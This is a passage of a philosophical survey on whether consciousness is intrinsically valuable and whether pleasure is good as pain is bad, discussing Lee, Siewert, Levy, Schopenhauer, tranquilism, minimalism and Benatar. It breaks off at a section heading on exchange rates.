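Kriegel distinguishes the value of consciousness in general from the value of particular kinds of consciousness. Suppose that fish and birds were valuable but other animals were not. If someone asked whether animals are valuable, we could correctly answer "yes", because some kinds are, or "no", because being an animal is not what makes those kinds valuable. Siewert's choice gives us a reason to say that some kinds of consciousness are valuable, but the neutral view also accepts that they are.

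Lee argues that a property is not intrinsically valuable just because some of its instances are. Existing while enjoying a meal is good, for example, but this hardly settles whether existence itself is good.

To show that the same reasoning could support the view that consciousness is bad, Lee imagines a philosopher in Hell, where every life is an endless series of pains, fears and failures. From the experiences around her, she might conclude that consciousness is bad in itself and that zombies are lucky. We would say she has generalised from an unrepresentative sample, but a defender of the positive view who generalises from a more comfortable life makes the same mistake.

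Knowledge does not seem to have this problem. It can have bad results, but it is hard to think of any knowledge that is bad in itself, whereas pain is as typical an experience as pleasure. A defender could compare consciousness to achievement instead. Some philosophers think that even a man who succeeds in murdering a cat has achieved something of slight value, despite the evil of what he did. Lee replies that anyone who doubts the claim about consciousness will probably doubt this one too.

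Defenders also say that consciousness is marvellous and mysterious, and that a world without it would be dark. Lee answers by imagining an ancient thinker who praises light in the same terms. Light seems almost magical, it lets us see, and a world without it would literally be dark, but this gives us little reason to think that light is good in itself.

The positive view could still be true. These arguments show only that its defenders need better support than good examples and expressions of wonder. Lee thinks their best option is to appeal directly to intuition, and has designed three thought experiments to help them do so carefully.

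### A creature that experiences only faint brightness

Each thought experiment compares two worlds, each containing only one creature. The creatures are as alike as possible, except that only one is conscious. This is a version of the isolation test, though nobody can isolate consciousness completely, because every experience has some particular character.

In Lee's first comparison, one creature experiences a slight brightness, which it neither likes nor dislikes, and nothing else. The other is in a dreamless sleep for as long as it exists. Anyone who judges that the first creature's world is better holds some form of the positive view. Lee can't see why it would be better.

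Lee warns readers not to confuse what they prefer with what they judge to be better. Many people would prefer a universe full of light to a dark one without thinking that light has intrinsic value. Lee also advises replacing the brightness with a low rumble or a salty taste, in case readers merely think well of brightness.

### A creature that is only in pain

The second comparison measures how much value consciousness is thought to have. The conscious creature now feels only pain, and we increase the pain until the two worlds seem equally good. Let *c* be the value of being conscious and *p* the disvalue of the pain. If nothing else in either world matters, the conscious world is worth *c* − *p* and the other is worth 0, so they are equal when *c* = *p*. Someone who thinks the worlds are equally good when the pain is as bad as an intense migraine must accept that being conscious is as good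 as an intense migraine is bad.

Nagel seems to hold what Lee calls a substantial positive view, on which *c* is fairly large. This view implies that a creature could be better off in uncompensated pain for its whole existence than feeling nothing. But few people think a dental patient is better off awake during a root canal. A defender could say that losing consciousness for an hour is different from never having it. Lee therefore imagines a person whose dental surgery lasts a lifetime, and finds it even harder to believe that this person is better off awake.

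Lee considers two ways to avoid this result. One is to say that *c* and *p* are too different to compare. But a world containing only torture is clearly worse than an unconscious one, so some comparison must be possible. The other is to say that pain cancels the value of consciousness, as some people think cruelty cancels the value of a sadist's pleasure. But the sadist's case is supposed to be an exception, and pain is an ordinary kind of experience.

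On the minimal positive view, *c* is so small that even the faintest and briefest pain outweighs it. The view gives the expected answer about the dental patient but still ranks an experience of faint brightness above dreamless sleep. Lee finds it more plausible than the substantial view, but notes that it makes the value of consciousness negligible and that people easily mistake a preference for a weak intuition about value.

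The minimal view faces another difficulty if pains can become fainter without limit, because any positive value consciousness has would then be greater than the disvalue of some possible pain. Its defenders must therefore claim either that there is a faintest possible pain or that any pain, however faint, outweighs the value of consciousness.

### Varying the quantity of consciousness

So far *c* has been the same for every creature, but on the scalar positive view it increases with how conscious the creature is. A slight pain might outweigh the value of a fly's consciousness, while only an intense pain would outweigh the value of a human's. In the third comparison, Lee therefore varies both the pain and the quantity of consciousness, and considers where they balance.

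Lee considers this the most attractive version of the positive view, but it needs a way to measure consciousness. If experiences are made of simpler ones, we might count the simplest parts. We might instead count the dimensions along which a creature's experience can vary. Lee does not develop either idea, and some philosophers doubt that consciousness comes in quantities.

Its defenders also have to decide whether *c* has a ceiling. If it doesn't, for any agony there could be a creature so conscious that it would be better off suffering that agony, with no good experiences to compensate, than feeling nothing. If there is a ceiling, some pains are too bad for any amount of consciousness to outweigh. This is easier to believe, but defenders would have to explain why extra consciousness eventually adds almost no value.

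The table shows how each view ranks the conscious world against the unconscious one.

| View | Faint brightness | Faint pain | Agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Equal | Worse | Worse |
| Minimal positive | Slightly better | Worse | Worse |
| Substantial positive | Better | Better | Worse, unless *c* is very large |
| Scalar positive | Better | Better if the creature is conscious enough | Depends on the ceiling |

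### Where argument ends and intuition begins

Lee finds it hard to believe that being in pain could ever be better for a creature than being unconscious, other things being equal. Lee says that readers who disagree may have reached "intuitional bedrock". Some people have told Lee that the neutral view is so obvious that hardly anyone would reject it, while others have objected that the positive view is more compelling than Lee allows. These conflicting reactions suggest that neither view is obvious.

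Neither view has the highest certainty by Sidgwick's standard, because competent judges disagree. The comparisons still favour the neutral view somewhat. The substantial view conflicts with what nearly everyone thinks about the dental patient, and the other two avoid this conflict only by making consciousness worth very little or by relying on a measure that nobody has.

### The value of having a viewpoint

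Elkatip Hatipoğlu (2023), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Consciousness*, objects that Lee confuses consciousness with its instances. On this reading, Lee argues that if consciousness were good, every experience would be good, but pain is not, so consciousness is not good. Lee then argues in the same way from happiness that consciousness is not bad. Elkatip Hatipoğlu rejects the first step of both arguments, because being conscious at all might have a value separate from that of any particular experience.

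This is a fair point about value, but Lee can accept it. Lee allows that consciousness might add something good to a pain that is bad overall, and the second comparison is designed to measure how much. But Lee objects that nobody has given a good reason to think consciousness does add anything good.

Elkatip Hatipoğlu offers an example from the Norwegian film *The Bothersome Man* (2006). Andreas finds himself in a city where life goes on as usual but nobody feels anything. He throws himself in front of a train and feels no pain. One day he smells a pie, and he risks his life to find out where the smell comes from. Elkatip Hatipoğlu thinks Andreas would have done the same for the smell of rotten eggs, because he wants any experience at all.

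But a man this desperate already seems to feel something unpleasant, and the smell might be good for him only because it relieves his desperation. Elkatip Hatipoğlu also cites an experiment in which people watching a monotonous film gave themselves electric shocks, while people watching a sad film weren't inclined to. This suggests that people will put up with some pain to escape boredom. Since boredom is itself unpleasant, the experiment is little evidence about whether a shock is better than feeling nothing.

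Elkatip Hatipoğlu then suggests asking about the value of having a viewpoint, by which she means a subject's acquaintance with her own inner life. This allows comparisons of degree, such as whether a subject who sees and hears has something better than a subject who only sees. To set aside the usefulness of hearing, we should imagine that both subjects are brains in vats, with no outside world to hear about. If hearing still made things better, its value would be epistemic, because it would consist in being acquainted with more of one's own mind.

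Elkatip Hatipoğlu leaves open whether hearing would make things better for the brain in the vat. The proposal describes what kind of value consciousness would have, without showing that it has any. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, Shepherd (2024) gives a reason to doubt that it does: people are acquainted with many trivial experiences, such as a slight breeze on the arm, and these do not seem to matter.

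### Whether consciousness is sublime

Consciousness might instead have aesthetic value. Niikawa (2025), in *Consciousness Is Sublime*, argues for this from three premises:

1. Feeling awe at something gives a person some reason to believe that it is sublime.
2. Niikawa feels awe at consciousness when attending to certain features of it.
3. Nothing defeats the reason that this awe provides.

The features are that consciousness is mysterious, that it makes well-being possible, and that it organises many sights, thoughts and feelings into a whole. The first premise treats awe, like other emotions, as some evidence about its object. If a wasp frightens you, that is some reason to think the wasp is dangerous, though you could learn that it isn't.

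Niikawa considers the objection that most people feel no awe at their own consciousness. If one man found the chewing gum on a pavement beautiful, everyone else's disgust would count against his judgement. Niikawa replies that people asked whether consciousness is sublime would be puzzled rather than disgusted or bored. Niikawa adds that appreciating consciousness, like appreciating contemporary art, takes understanding and the right kind of attention, and accepts that if people who had both still felt no awe, this would be evidence against the conclusion.

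Niikawa also argues that consciousness can be sublime even though no physical feature makes it so. The sublimity of a landscape depends on its rocks and glaciers, but Niikawa holds that abstract things such as mathematical laws, which have no physical features, can be sublime too.

Even if consciousness is sublime, it may not be good that a particular creature is conscious. Niikawa compares the awe that consciousness inspires to what he felt watching Notre-Dame burn, and nobody would conclude from that awe that the fire was good. Similarly, consciousness in Hell would be as mysterious and complex as it is here, yet it might not be good to be conscious there. The argument also supports the value of rich experience better than the value of bare consciousness, because a creature that experiences only faint brightness has almost no complexity to admire.

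### Necessary for value or valuable in itself

The neutral view need not make consciousness unimportant, because consciousness could be necessary for anything to be good or bad for a creature without being good in itself. Someone could also think that consciousness is good in itself but not necessary for all value, and so agree with Moore that a beautiful world has value even if nobody sees it.

In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) argues that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, a being whose life can go well or badly for it. But Lee doubts that consciousness itself makes a life go better. It makes sense to ask whether you are better off than your neighbour, but not whether you are better off than McDonald's.

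Lee imagines a subject called Zero, who can experience only grey and can't enjoy, want or know anything. Nothing could make Zero's life better or worse. Lee still counts Zero as a welfare subject with a welfare of zero, just as physicists say a photon has zero charge.

Lee claims that consciousness explains why a being has a welfare at all. Saying only that consciousness is necessary for welfare would be too weak because, as Lee points out, most good things also require atoms, and nobody thinks that being made of atoms is ethically important.

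This suggests another reason people refuse Siewert's operation. If a zombie has no welfare, nothing after the operation could be good for you, even success. Kriegel describes a version by Siewert in which a deity promises to satisfy most of your current desires after you become a zombie. Suppose the deity plans to destroy this zombie after a week and replace it with another. That seems no worse for you. A person could therefore refuse the operation without thinking that faint brightness is better than dreamless sleep.

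### Vulcans

The philosopher David Chalmers imagines creatures he calls Vulcans, after the characters in *Star Trek*, who are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They still value things and have goals, such as advancing science or raising a family. Niikawa reports that Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one just to save an hour on the way to work. If so, a conscious being can matter morally even if nothing feels good or bad to it.

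Others disagree. Shepherd quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia on angels who do what is right because it is right and feel nothing when they succeed or fail. DeGrazia thinks that if they have no feelings about their aims, they have nothing at stake.

Shepherd's earlier book supports DeGrazia on the value of experience. It describes Koharu, an expert wine taster whose emotions have gone flat. She can still tell that a wine is excellent, but she neither likes nor dislikes drinking it. Shepherd concluded that her experience was neither good nor bad, because an experience has value only if it includes some feeling such as pleasure or sadness.

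By 2024 Shepherd was less certain and looked for an explanation of why Vulcans matter. Their experience may be rich enough to matter, even though an experience of faint brightness is not. But if a single neutral experience has no value, it is unclear why having more of them would add any. Shepherd imagines laboratory-grown brain tissue that passively receives vivid visual experiences, and doubts that it would have any interests.

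The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests that a Vulcan matters because it consciously registers whether its goals succeed. Shepherd asks why it has to register this consciously, and prefers the explanation that consciousness puts Vulcans in touch with valuable things. But a zombie could also know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble, and could plan to pursue what it thought valuable. If Vulcans matter because of such knowledge and plans, then zombies seem to matter too. Shepherd therefore thinks that anyone moved by the Vulcan example should feel some pressure to deny that a being must be conscious to matter.

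Kagan thinks it can be wrong to harm a being that has no feelings. In an example Shepherd quotes, a scientist is about to dissect a small robot that has no feelings when its robot mother begs him to stop. Kagan has no doubt that it would be wrong to continue. Kriegel replies that words like "desperately" in the story prompt readers to imagine feelings that the robots do not have.

The Vulcan example gives little support to the positive view, because whatever value Vulcans' lives have seems to come mostly from their goals. Without those goals, a Vulcan would have only neutral experiences, much like the creature that sees faint brightness.

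But it doesn't follow that a zombie's goals matter as well, because goals might matter only when they belong to somebody conscious. Shepherd thinks this combination looks ad hoc, but Lee's later theory gives a reason for it. If consciousness makes a being a welfare subject, a zombie can achieve its goals without anybody being better off. Lee notes that someone could consistently say that even thermostats have desires of a sort and that only conscious beings benefit when their desires are satisfied, though this is not Lee's own view. A person who thinks zombies matter will also reject this theory of welfare subjects, so the theory won't settle the disagreement.

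### Sceptics about the importance of consciousness

In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) argues that philosophers greatly overestimate what consciousness contributes. Levy reports being conscious but finds most of the experience neither intense nor rich. For example, the feel of listening to John Coltrane's saxophone does not seem to be what makes the music uplifting.

Levy thinks that much of the value credited to consciousness belongs to access consciousness, which concerns what information a person can use, not how anything feels. The philosopher Gwen Bradford describes a prisoner who wants his children to flourish but can't find out whether they do. She says he would be much better off if he were conscious of their flourishing. Levy replies that the prisoner lacks information, which a zombie prisoner, who feels nothing, could also receive.

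Levy argued in 2014 that if a good life consists in getting what one wants, consciousness usually makes no difference to whether a life is good. In Levy's account, Siewert replies that some of the things he wants are feelings, such as the feeling of the sun on his cheeks, which his zombie duplicate could never have. Levy answers that an unsatisfied desire, such as his own wish to play football for Arsenal, does not stop a being from mattering or from doing well in other ways.

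Levy also doubts that everyone would refuse to become a zombie. The heroes of Homer's *Iliad* prized glory above life, so they might have given up consciousness to win it. If so, our own refusal could reflect the values of our time. But Levy admits that the Greeks could have valued consciousness very highly and glory even more. And in the *Odyssey*, the dead Achilles says he would rather be a poor man's labourer than king of the dead.

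Levy's best argument is against philosophers who hold that conscious beings have a dignity that forbids sacrificing one for the benefit of others. Mice are almost certainly conscious, so this view seems to imply that we may not trap a few of them to protect grain that many people depend on. Levy concludes that other mental abilities must also affect how much a being matters. This is a good objection to basing dignity on consciousness alone, but it does not show that consciousness is unnecessary, since dignity could require both consciousness and other abilities.

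The philosopher François Kammerer is sceptical for a different reason. According to Levy, Kammerer argues that if materialism is true, introspection misleads people about consciousness, and nobody could know even in principle how conscious different species are. In that case, consciousness could not explain why some species matter more than others. The argument would also cast doubt on Sinhababu's claim that people can reliably find goodness in pleasure through introspection. But Levy is not wholly convinced, and most philosophers reject the view of introspection the argument depends on.

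Levy makes an exception for pain, saying that it seems bad at least in large part because of how it feels. Levy also allows that consciousness may contribute a great deal to some of what makes life worth living. A zombie having a root canal might flinch and ask for more anaesthetic, but if Levy is right, much of what makes the operation bad for a conscious patient would be missing.

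## Whether good and bad experiences can be justified in the same way

Levy's exception for pain is not unusual. People are often surer that pain is bad than that pleasure is good. In *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, Mathison (2018) quotes Crisp's remark that many people find hedonism more plausible as an account of what is bad for us than of what is good for us.

The parity thesis is that whatever justifies calling suffering bad equally justifies calling pleasure good, and vice versa. If it is true, someone who accepts that the pain of a burn is bad in itself has no principled way to deny that the pleasure of a warm bath is good in itself. But if it is false, we might have excellent reasons to prevent suffering and much weaker reasons, or none, to think that any experience is good.

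### Putting pleasure in the place of suffering

One way to test the thesis is to check whether each kind of justification for "suffering is bad" also works for "pleasure is good".

| Basis | Applied to pleasure | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection | Pleasure feels good, as pain feels bad | Equally well, unless nothing feels better than being untroubled |
| Self-evidence | Understanding the claim justifies believing it | Nearly as well, but more people dissent |
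| Desire | People seek pleasure, as they avoid pain | Equally well, unless all desire is a wish to escape something |
| Postulate | The claim explains what we believe about particular cases | Less well, because those beliefs are less firm |
| Attitudes | People like pleasure, as they dislike pain | Equally well |

An argument that works equally well for good and bad experiences may still fail for both. Massin argues in *Bad by Nature* that when we feel a pain, its badness does not seem to be something added to its painfulness, and concludes that being painful is a way of being bad. Massin notes that Goldstein argued similarly about pleasure. A person enjoying a peach doesn't notice first that the taste is pleasant and then that it is good. But Carlsmith's nihilist would reply to both arguments that "feels bad" and "feels good" only describe experiences.

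The argument from self-evidence is slightly weaker for the claim that pleasure is good than for the claim that pain is bad, because Sidgwick requires competent judges to agree. Stoics and nihilists deny both claims, but some philosophers deny only that pleasure is good. Many other people see nothing good in a torturer's enjoyment. This exception resembles Ross's exception for deserved pain, though more people probably find it plausible.

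A postulate should be included only if it explains something. Someone could adopt "suffering is bad" without "pleasure is good", and the system would be as consistent as the original or the one with the signs reversed. The dentist would still have a reason to use the anaesthetic, but no reason to put on music that pleased the patient without reducing the suffering. Most people think the music would be good, and the postulate about pleasure explains why. But they care much more about the anaesthetic, and would give up their belief about the music more easily.

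If value depends on attitudes, it is easy to defend the view that good and bad experiences can be justified in the same way. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, says that most philosophers who think well-being depends on attitudes agree that having a cat is good for someone who loves cats. For someone who hates cats, some say that not having a cat is good, while others have recently proposed that having one is bad. On the newer proposal, disliking something makes it bad just as liking something makes it good. Street's evolutionary argument also applies to both likes and dislikes, since natural selection can explain why our ancestors liked ripe fruit as easily as why they hated burns.

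### Equal support and equal weight

We could be equally justified in believing that pleasure is good and that suffering is bad, even if the worst suffering is far worse than the greatest pleasure is good. Similarly, a surveyor can be as sure that a hill is 100 metres high as that a trench is 1,000 metres deep.

Mathison thinks that pain outweighs pleasure for two reasons. The first is that some pains are more intense than any pleasure. A massage is pleasant for an hour but stops being pleasant after enough hours, whereas being burned with more matches hurts more. Mathison can think of no pleasure as intense as the pain of torture. The second is that a pain is worse for a person than an equally intense pleasure is good. Moore also thought pain a far worse evil than pleasure is a good, and warned that "we have no title whatever to assume" that ethics is symmetrical. But neither denied that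 pleasure has some value.

Comparing a pleasure with a pain of equal intensity requires a common scale. Mathison's evidence for one comes from familiar experiences. Hospital patients can usefully rate their pain from one to ten, and most people would agree that torture is more intense than the pleasure of eating a jelly bean. Pleasure and pain also both take up attention, and when one is strong it leaves less attention for the other. A person can enjoy a back rub while her foot aches, but not during an amputation. Tännsjö (2007), in *Narrow Hedonism*, holds that a person's whole experience at any time has a single hedonic level, which is how good or bad that experience feels.

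These considerations make rough comparisons plausible, but they are not measurements. The woman with the aching foot might have one overall level of feeling, or a pleasure and a pain on two separate scales. Even a single scale would not establish parity between pleasure and pain. It might run from agony through a neutral midpoint to pleasure, or it might stop at feeling untroubled.

People may also have a stronger duty to relieve suffering than to give pleasure, even where the two matter equally to the people affected. Mathison describes a case by the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. A healthy young woman learns that she will soon develop one of two conditions, each with a 50% chance. One would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometres, and the other would leave her in bed most of the time. She can take a drug that would prevent the mild condition or one that would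 make the severe condition slightly less severe, but not both.

Surveys by Nord and colleagues, which Mathison cites, found that people are generally indifferent between two such treatments for themselves. But when asked which patients to help, they preferred treating one person with the severe condition to treating a few hundred with the mild one. People can evidently think two benefits are equally valuable to those who receive them and still give priority to whoever is worse off. So our urge to help people who are suffering before people who are merely not enjoying themselves is poor evidence that enjoyment has no value.

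### Schopenhauer on pleasure as relief

Mathison imagines someone on the way to buy an ice cream who has to stop because of excruciating back pain. This person misses the pleasure of the ice cream but also has the pain, so the badness of pain can't be merely the absence of pleasure. The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) would have agreed, but he thought that pleasure is merely the absence or removal of pain.

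Schopenhauer called all pleasure "negative", meaning that it consists in the removal of a lack. In his view, to want something is already to feel a lack, and satisfaction ends both the lack and the pleasure of filling it. Boredom follows unless a new want appears. He pointed out that people hardly notice their health until they lose it, and that epics and plays end once the hero has won because they could only go on to show that he was no better off than before.

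Fox (2022), in *Does Schopenhauer accept any positive pleasures?*, explains that on this view no state is better than painlessness. People who have just escaped pain feel so much better that they mistake a neutral state for a good one. Relief can make a life less bad, but adding neutral states to a life that contains some pain can never make it good. Schopenhauer therefore denied both that pleasure is good in itself and that its absence is bad. Bather Woods argues that Schopenhauer's case for pessimism could allow such pleasures to have some value for us.

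Schopenhauer needed his claim that pleasure is only relief to have no exceptions. If even one pleasure were more than relief, Fox says, an optimist could ask how many such pleasures a life contains and whether they make up for its pains.

Plato had already suggested some exceptions. In the *Republic*, he agreed that people mistake relief from hunger or thirst for real pleasure. But a person can enjoy the smell of a rose without having longed for it. She can also enjoy thinking about something she already knows, and this can't be because she lacked the knowledge. Simmons's examples in *A Thousand Pleasures are Not Worth a Single Pain* are eating a delicious meal, looking back on an achievement and looking forward to something.

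On Fox's reading, Schopenhauer answered that an unsatisfied want hurts only when we are conscious of it, so a pleasure can relieve pain by distracting us from our wants as well as by satisfying them. A woman who stops to smell a rose on her way to work may briefly forget that she is worried about money.

This could explain part of her enjoyment, but a difficult sum might take her mind off money just as completely and be much less pleasant. Schopenhauer would have to say that the rose removes more distress than the sum, and we have no reason to believe this unless we already accept his theory. People with few worries also seem to enjoy roses at least as much as people with many.

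Schopenhauer also argued that all desire is an attempt to escape something bad. According to Fox, in *All Desire is Aversion*, the argument starts from cases everyone accepts, such as a hungry person wanting to be rid of the distress of hunger, and tries to show that all desires are like this. If it works, Mill was wrong to treat the desire for pleasure as evidence that pleasure is good. But it doesn't explain the woman's enjoyment of the rose, since she hadn't wanted it.

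### Tranquilism and minimalist views

In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) defends a related view that draws on Buddhism and Epicurus. According to tranquilism, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for a person if and only if she has no craving for change. A craving is a felt need for the present experience to be different, such as a smoker's need for a cigarette or a walker's need to take off a tight shoe. Gloor distinguishes cravings from preferences, which people keep while they are asleep, and from considered wishes, such as wanting a university degree. On this view, cravings are bad, stronger cravings are worse, and pain is bad because of the craving for it to end.

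Gloor asks us to imagine lying comfortably in bed, half asleep, at three in the morning. We learn that if we got up and walked through the cold for a minute, we could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of our lives, but we would remember nothing of it afterwards. Gloor thinks it would be perfectly reasonable to stay in bed. Similarly, someone absorbed in a meal of potatoes who wants nothing else is having as good an experience as someone eating pizza, even if pizza gives more pleasure.

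On this view, pleasure is useful because it drives out cravings, but it is not good in itself. Its absence is bad only if someone craves it. Gloor adds that dreamless sleep is as good as bliss, since a sleeper has no cravings either. The view concerns only the value of experiences, so a tranquilist can still think it matters whether people achieve their goals. Gloor suspects that moments like holding one's newborn child seem valuable largely because of what they mean in a person's life, and that they would lose much of their appeal if they rested on false memories.

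Gloor is right that the person in bed is not making a mistake, but people can reasonably turn down good things, especially when they are sleepy. The argument that the potatoes are no worse than the pizza depends on judging each moment from the inside. While eating the potatoes, the diner doesn't feel that anything is missing, and only someone comparing the two meals from outside would say that the pizza was better. But tranquilists also compare from outside when they say that a mild craving is less bad than a desperate one, since nobody has both at once. If we can rank two cravings by how strong they feel, we need a reason not to rank two pleasures in the same way.

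Minimalist views extend this idea beyond cravings and define a good life entirely by the absence of bad things. According to Knutsson and Vinding, lives are either flawed or flawless, and nothing could be better than a flawless life. They accept that people feel excitement or gladness, but deny that such feelings are a positive counterpart to suffering or have value for their own sake. In *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing*, Vinding shows that minimalism doesn't have to be about feelings. For example, a minimalist can say that lacking autonomy is bad for people, but that having it brings them at most to an untroubled level.

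All these views deny that pleasure is good in itself. Knutsson and Vinding also accept that preventing severe suffering should come first, but they treat this as a separate claim. It concerns how much weight severe suffering should get, so a person can accept it and still believe that pleasure is good in itself.

### Whether anything feels better than being undisturbed

Knutsson (2022) argues that no experience feels better than a completely undisturbed one. The philosopher Tim O'Keefe offers an apparent counterexample in which a person who is warm, full and not thirsty eats a small chocolate and greatly enjoys it. It seems obvious that she feels better than before.

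Knutsson replies that she may not have been undisturbed before the chocolate. She could have been warm and full but also slightly bored, restless or worried. Knutsson defines an undisturbed experience as one free of 52 unpleasant feelings that an encyclopedia lists under pain, from ache to vexation, and of many others, such as feeling overworked or that something ought to be better. The chocolate might please her only by removing some of these feelings.

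This makes the claim hard to refute, but also hard to support. If people are hardly ever undisturbed, few can say from experience whether chocolate would improve such a state.

Knutsson gives other reasons too. When Knutsson attends to pleasant experiences, there seems to be nothing positive about them. We can explain what people do as attempts to reduce boredom, frustration and the like. A theory with only disturbances and their absence is simpler than one with pleasure, pain and a neutral state between them. Knutsson concludes only that the question is open.

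But someone could use the last two reasons to defend the opposite theory, on which all experiences are more or less pleasant and pain is just a lack of pleasure. This theory is equally simple, and it can explain why people avoid burns, since they would be seeking something more pleasant. We reject it because anyone who has been burned knows that a burn is more than a lack of pleasure. A person enjoying a chocolate seems to know in the same way that the enjoyment is more than a lack of boredom. Sinhababu finds this by introspection and Knutsson does not, but it would be unfair to trust introspection about the burn and dismiss it about the chocolate.

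Critics can make a similar complaint about value. *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure* (LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield 2023) quotes the political scientist Jamie Mayerfeld, who writes that suffering is evil in itself and then admits, "I'm afraid I have no argument for this claim." This doesn't embarrass him, because few moral claims seem to him more certain. Mayerfeld does not deny that happiness is good. But if he can reasonably stop there, someone who finds it certain that pleasure is good can do the same. Knutsson and Vinding picture empty space and see nothing that needs improving. Other people think it would be better if it contained a happy creature, and neither side has an argument here that the other lacks.

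A minimalist can reply that the two claims do differ in certainty. Vinding is certain that some people suffer so terribly that they believe no happiness could make up for it, but doubts that anyone experiences a pleasure so great that it seems to outweigh even the worst suffering. Vinding also describes two children who are perfectly content on the ground and must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off it. One would love the ride and the other would hate it, and most people would keep them both off.

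That seems right, but it may be because we think the fear matters more than the fun, or because forcing a child onto a ride is worse than refusing to let a child ride. To find out whether the fun has any value, we should consider the case without the frightened child. Most people would then let the other child ride and be glad she enjoyed it, even though she had been content on the ground.

### Benatar's four cells

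The philosopher David Benatar accepts that pleasure is good. His asymmetry is about the absence of pleasure and pain when nobody exists to feel them.

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

According to Mathison, Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit from it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. A person who never exists therefore avoids the pain of life, which is good, and misses its pleasures, which is not bad. Benatar concludes that it is wrong to have children.

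Benatar's asymmetry does not contradict the parity thesis, because it accepts that for people who exist, pleasure is as plainly good as pain is bad. Benatar denies only that the absence of pleasure is always bad. As Mathison notes, the asymmetry doesn't apply to people who already exist, because Benatar counts the absence of pleasure as bad when it deprives someone. If someone prevents a blind man from having his sight restored, the man is deprived of something even though he is no worse off than before.

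The asymmetry would explain why many people think that a couple should not conceive a child who would live in agony, but has no duty to conceive a child who would be happy. If the absence of pleasure is not bad when nobody is deprived of it, that absence gives the couple no reason to conceive the happy child.

But there are other explanations. Ross believed that we have a stronger duty not to harm people than to benefit them. The couple would harm the child in agony by conceiving it, but the weaker duty to benefit others might not require them to have a happy child. Knutsson and Vinding point out that there is a victim when someone suffers but none when a happy person is never born. This could explain why nobody can complain about not being conceived, even if the life they would have had was good. Both explanations are about what people owe one another, so they are compatible with putting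 "bad" in Benatar's fourth cell.

Benatar also has to explain why the cells in the right-hand column differ. If nobody exists, nobody enjoys the absence of pain, so perhaps he means that it is better than the pain would have been. But in that sense the absence of pleasure is worse than the pleasure would have been. If he says instead that an absence can't be bad unless it is bad for someone, it is hard to see how it could be good without being good for someone. He can reply that his four cells fit our beliefs about having children better than any others, but this is much less persuasive if we can explain those beliefs without the cells.

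### Pain that nobody minds

Pain asymbolia complicates the case of pain, which has seemed the easier one so far. People with this condition report that they feel pain but aren't bothered by it. Gloor cites them as support for tranquilism, if their pain really is as they describe it. If they don't crave an end to the pain, Gloor sees no moral reason to prevent it.

Rawlette could say that these people have lost a feeling of badness, and Street that they have lost an attitude, as each says of similar patients who have taken drugs. Massin defines a pain as a bodily episode that is bad in a certain way for the person who has it. So Massin must say either that these people are not in pain or that their pain is bad for them even though it doesn't bother them. Asymbolia may well be dangerous, since pain is a useful warning. That danger is a reason to want the warning, but it doesn't make the sensation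 itself bad.

The cases suggest that a painful sensation is bad in itself only if someone minds it. They do not count against parity, because there are similar cases for pleasure. Shepherd's wine taster Koharu, for example, no longer enjoyed even excellent wine, and without that enjoyment the taste no longer seems good.

Some people even enjoy sensations that usually hurt. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield report that the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues listed 29 examples of what they call benign masochism, including the burn of chilli, the fear on thrill rides and the sadness of sad films. Rozin and his colleagues think people enjoy these because the body reacts as if it were in danger while the person realises there is no danger. Someone who says unpleasantness is bad can answer that for these people the burn of chilli is not unpleasant, or at least not only unpleasant.

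### The view that neither has intrinsic value

LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield draw the more radical conclusion from such examples that pain is not bad in itself and pleasure is not good in itself. This preserves parity by rejecting both claims. They think virtue is good in itself, so they are not nihilists. They also accept that pain hurts, and deny only that it is therefore bad.

LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield think that if pain were bad in itself, it would be bad in every situation. But they consider grief entirely good when it is appropriate, and they also give the example of climbers who seek out "Type 2 Fun", which is horrible at the time and fun only afterwards. These climbers would lose interest in a route if it became easy, just as someone doing a crossword would lose interest if the puzzle became easy. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield think this is hard to explain if the climbers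 are putting up with something bad for the sake of something good, because a more painful climb can be a better one.

Their main example for pleasure is an assassin who enjoys the challenge of a long shot. They argue that his enjoyment makes the killing worse, whereas it would make the killing slightly less bad if pleasure were good in itself.

LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield use evolution to explain the mistake. Animals evolved the ability to feel pain because it helped them avoid harm, and the ability to feel pleasure because it led them to things that were good for them. People then confused these feelings with the harms and benefits they signal, which the two compare to shooting the messenger. On their view, pain is good when it makes us pull a hand out of a fire, and bad when it traumatises us or stops us from doing what we should.

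We can accept the examples without giving up either claim. If Moore was right about organic unities, pain could be bad in itself and still help make a climb worthwhile, because overcoming something unpleasant is part of the achievement. The assassin's pleasure could likewise be good for him while making what he does more horrible. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield find it strange that something good could make a situation worse, but this is less strange if we consider whom the pleasure is good for as well as the total value.

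The evolutionary explanation doesn't settle the matter either, because pain could have evolved as a signal and still be bad for the animal that feels it. The philosopher Gwen Bradford objects that when we think of people we love in excruciating pain, it is clear that the pain is bad for them, even if it serves some further good. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield answer that only the pain's unpleasantness is clear. A child who gets a measles vaccine, they say, has an unpleasant experience but not a bad one.

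Yet they accept that a painless treatment is generally preferable to a painful one. Suppose a child could be given either of two vaccines that work equally well and have no after-effects, but one of them hurts. If the pain does no harm and is not bad in itself, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer the painless one. If they reply that the painful one is more unpleasant, and that this is reason enough to spare the child, they already accept most of what other philosophers mean by calling pain bad in itself. The same question arises about pleasure if two lunches differ only in that the child would enjoy one of them.

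## Whether a whole conscious life can be shown to be worth having

Even if everyone agreed that pleasure is good and suffering is bad, we still wouldn't know whether a particular life is worth having, because nearly every life contains both. A woman who has had a happy marriage and ten years of migraines would need to know how much happiness makes up for a migraine.

### Exchange rates

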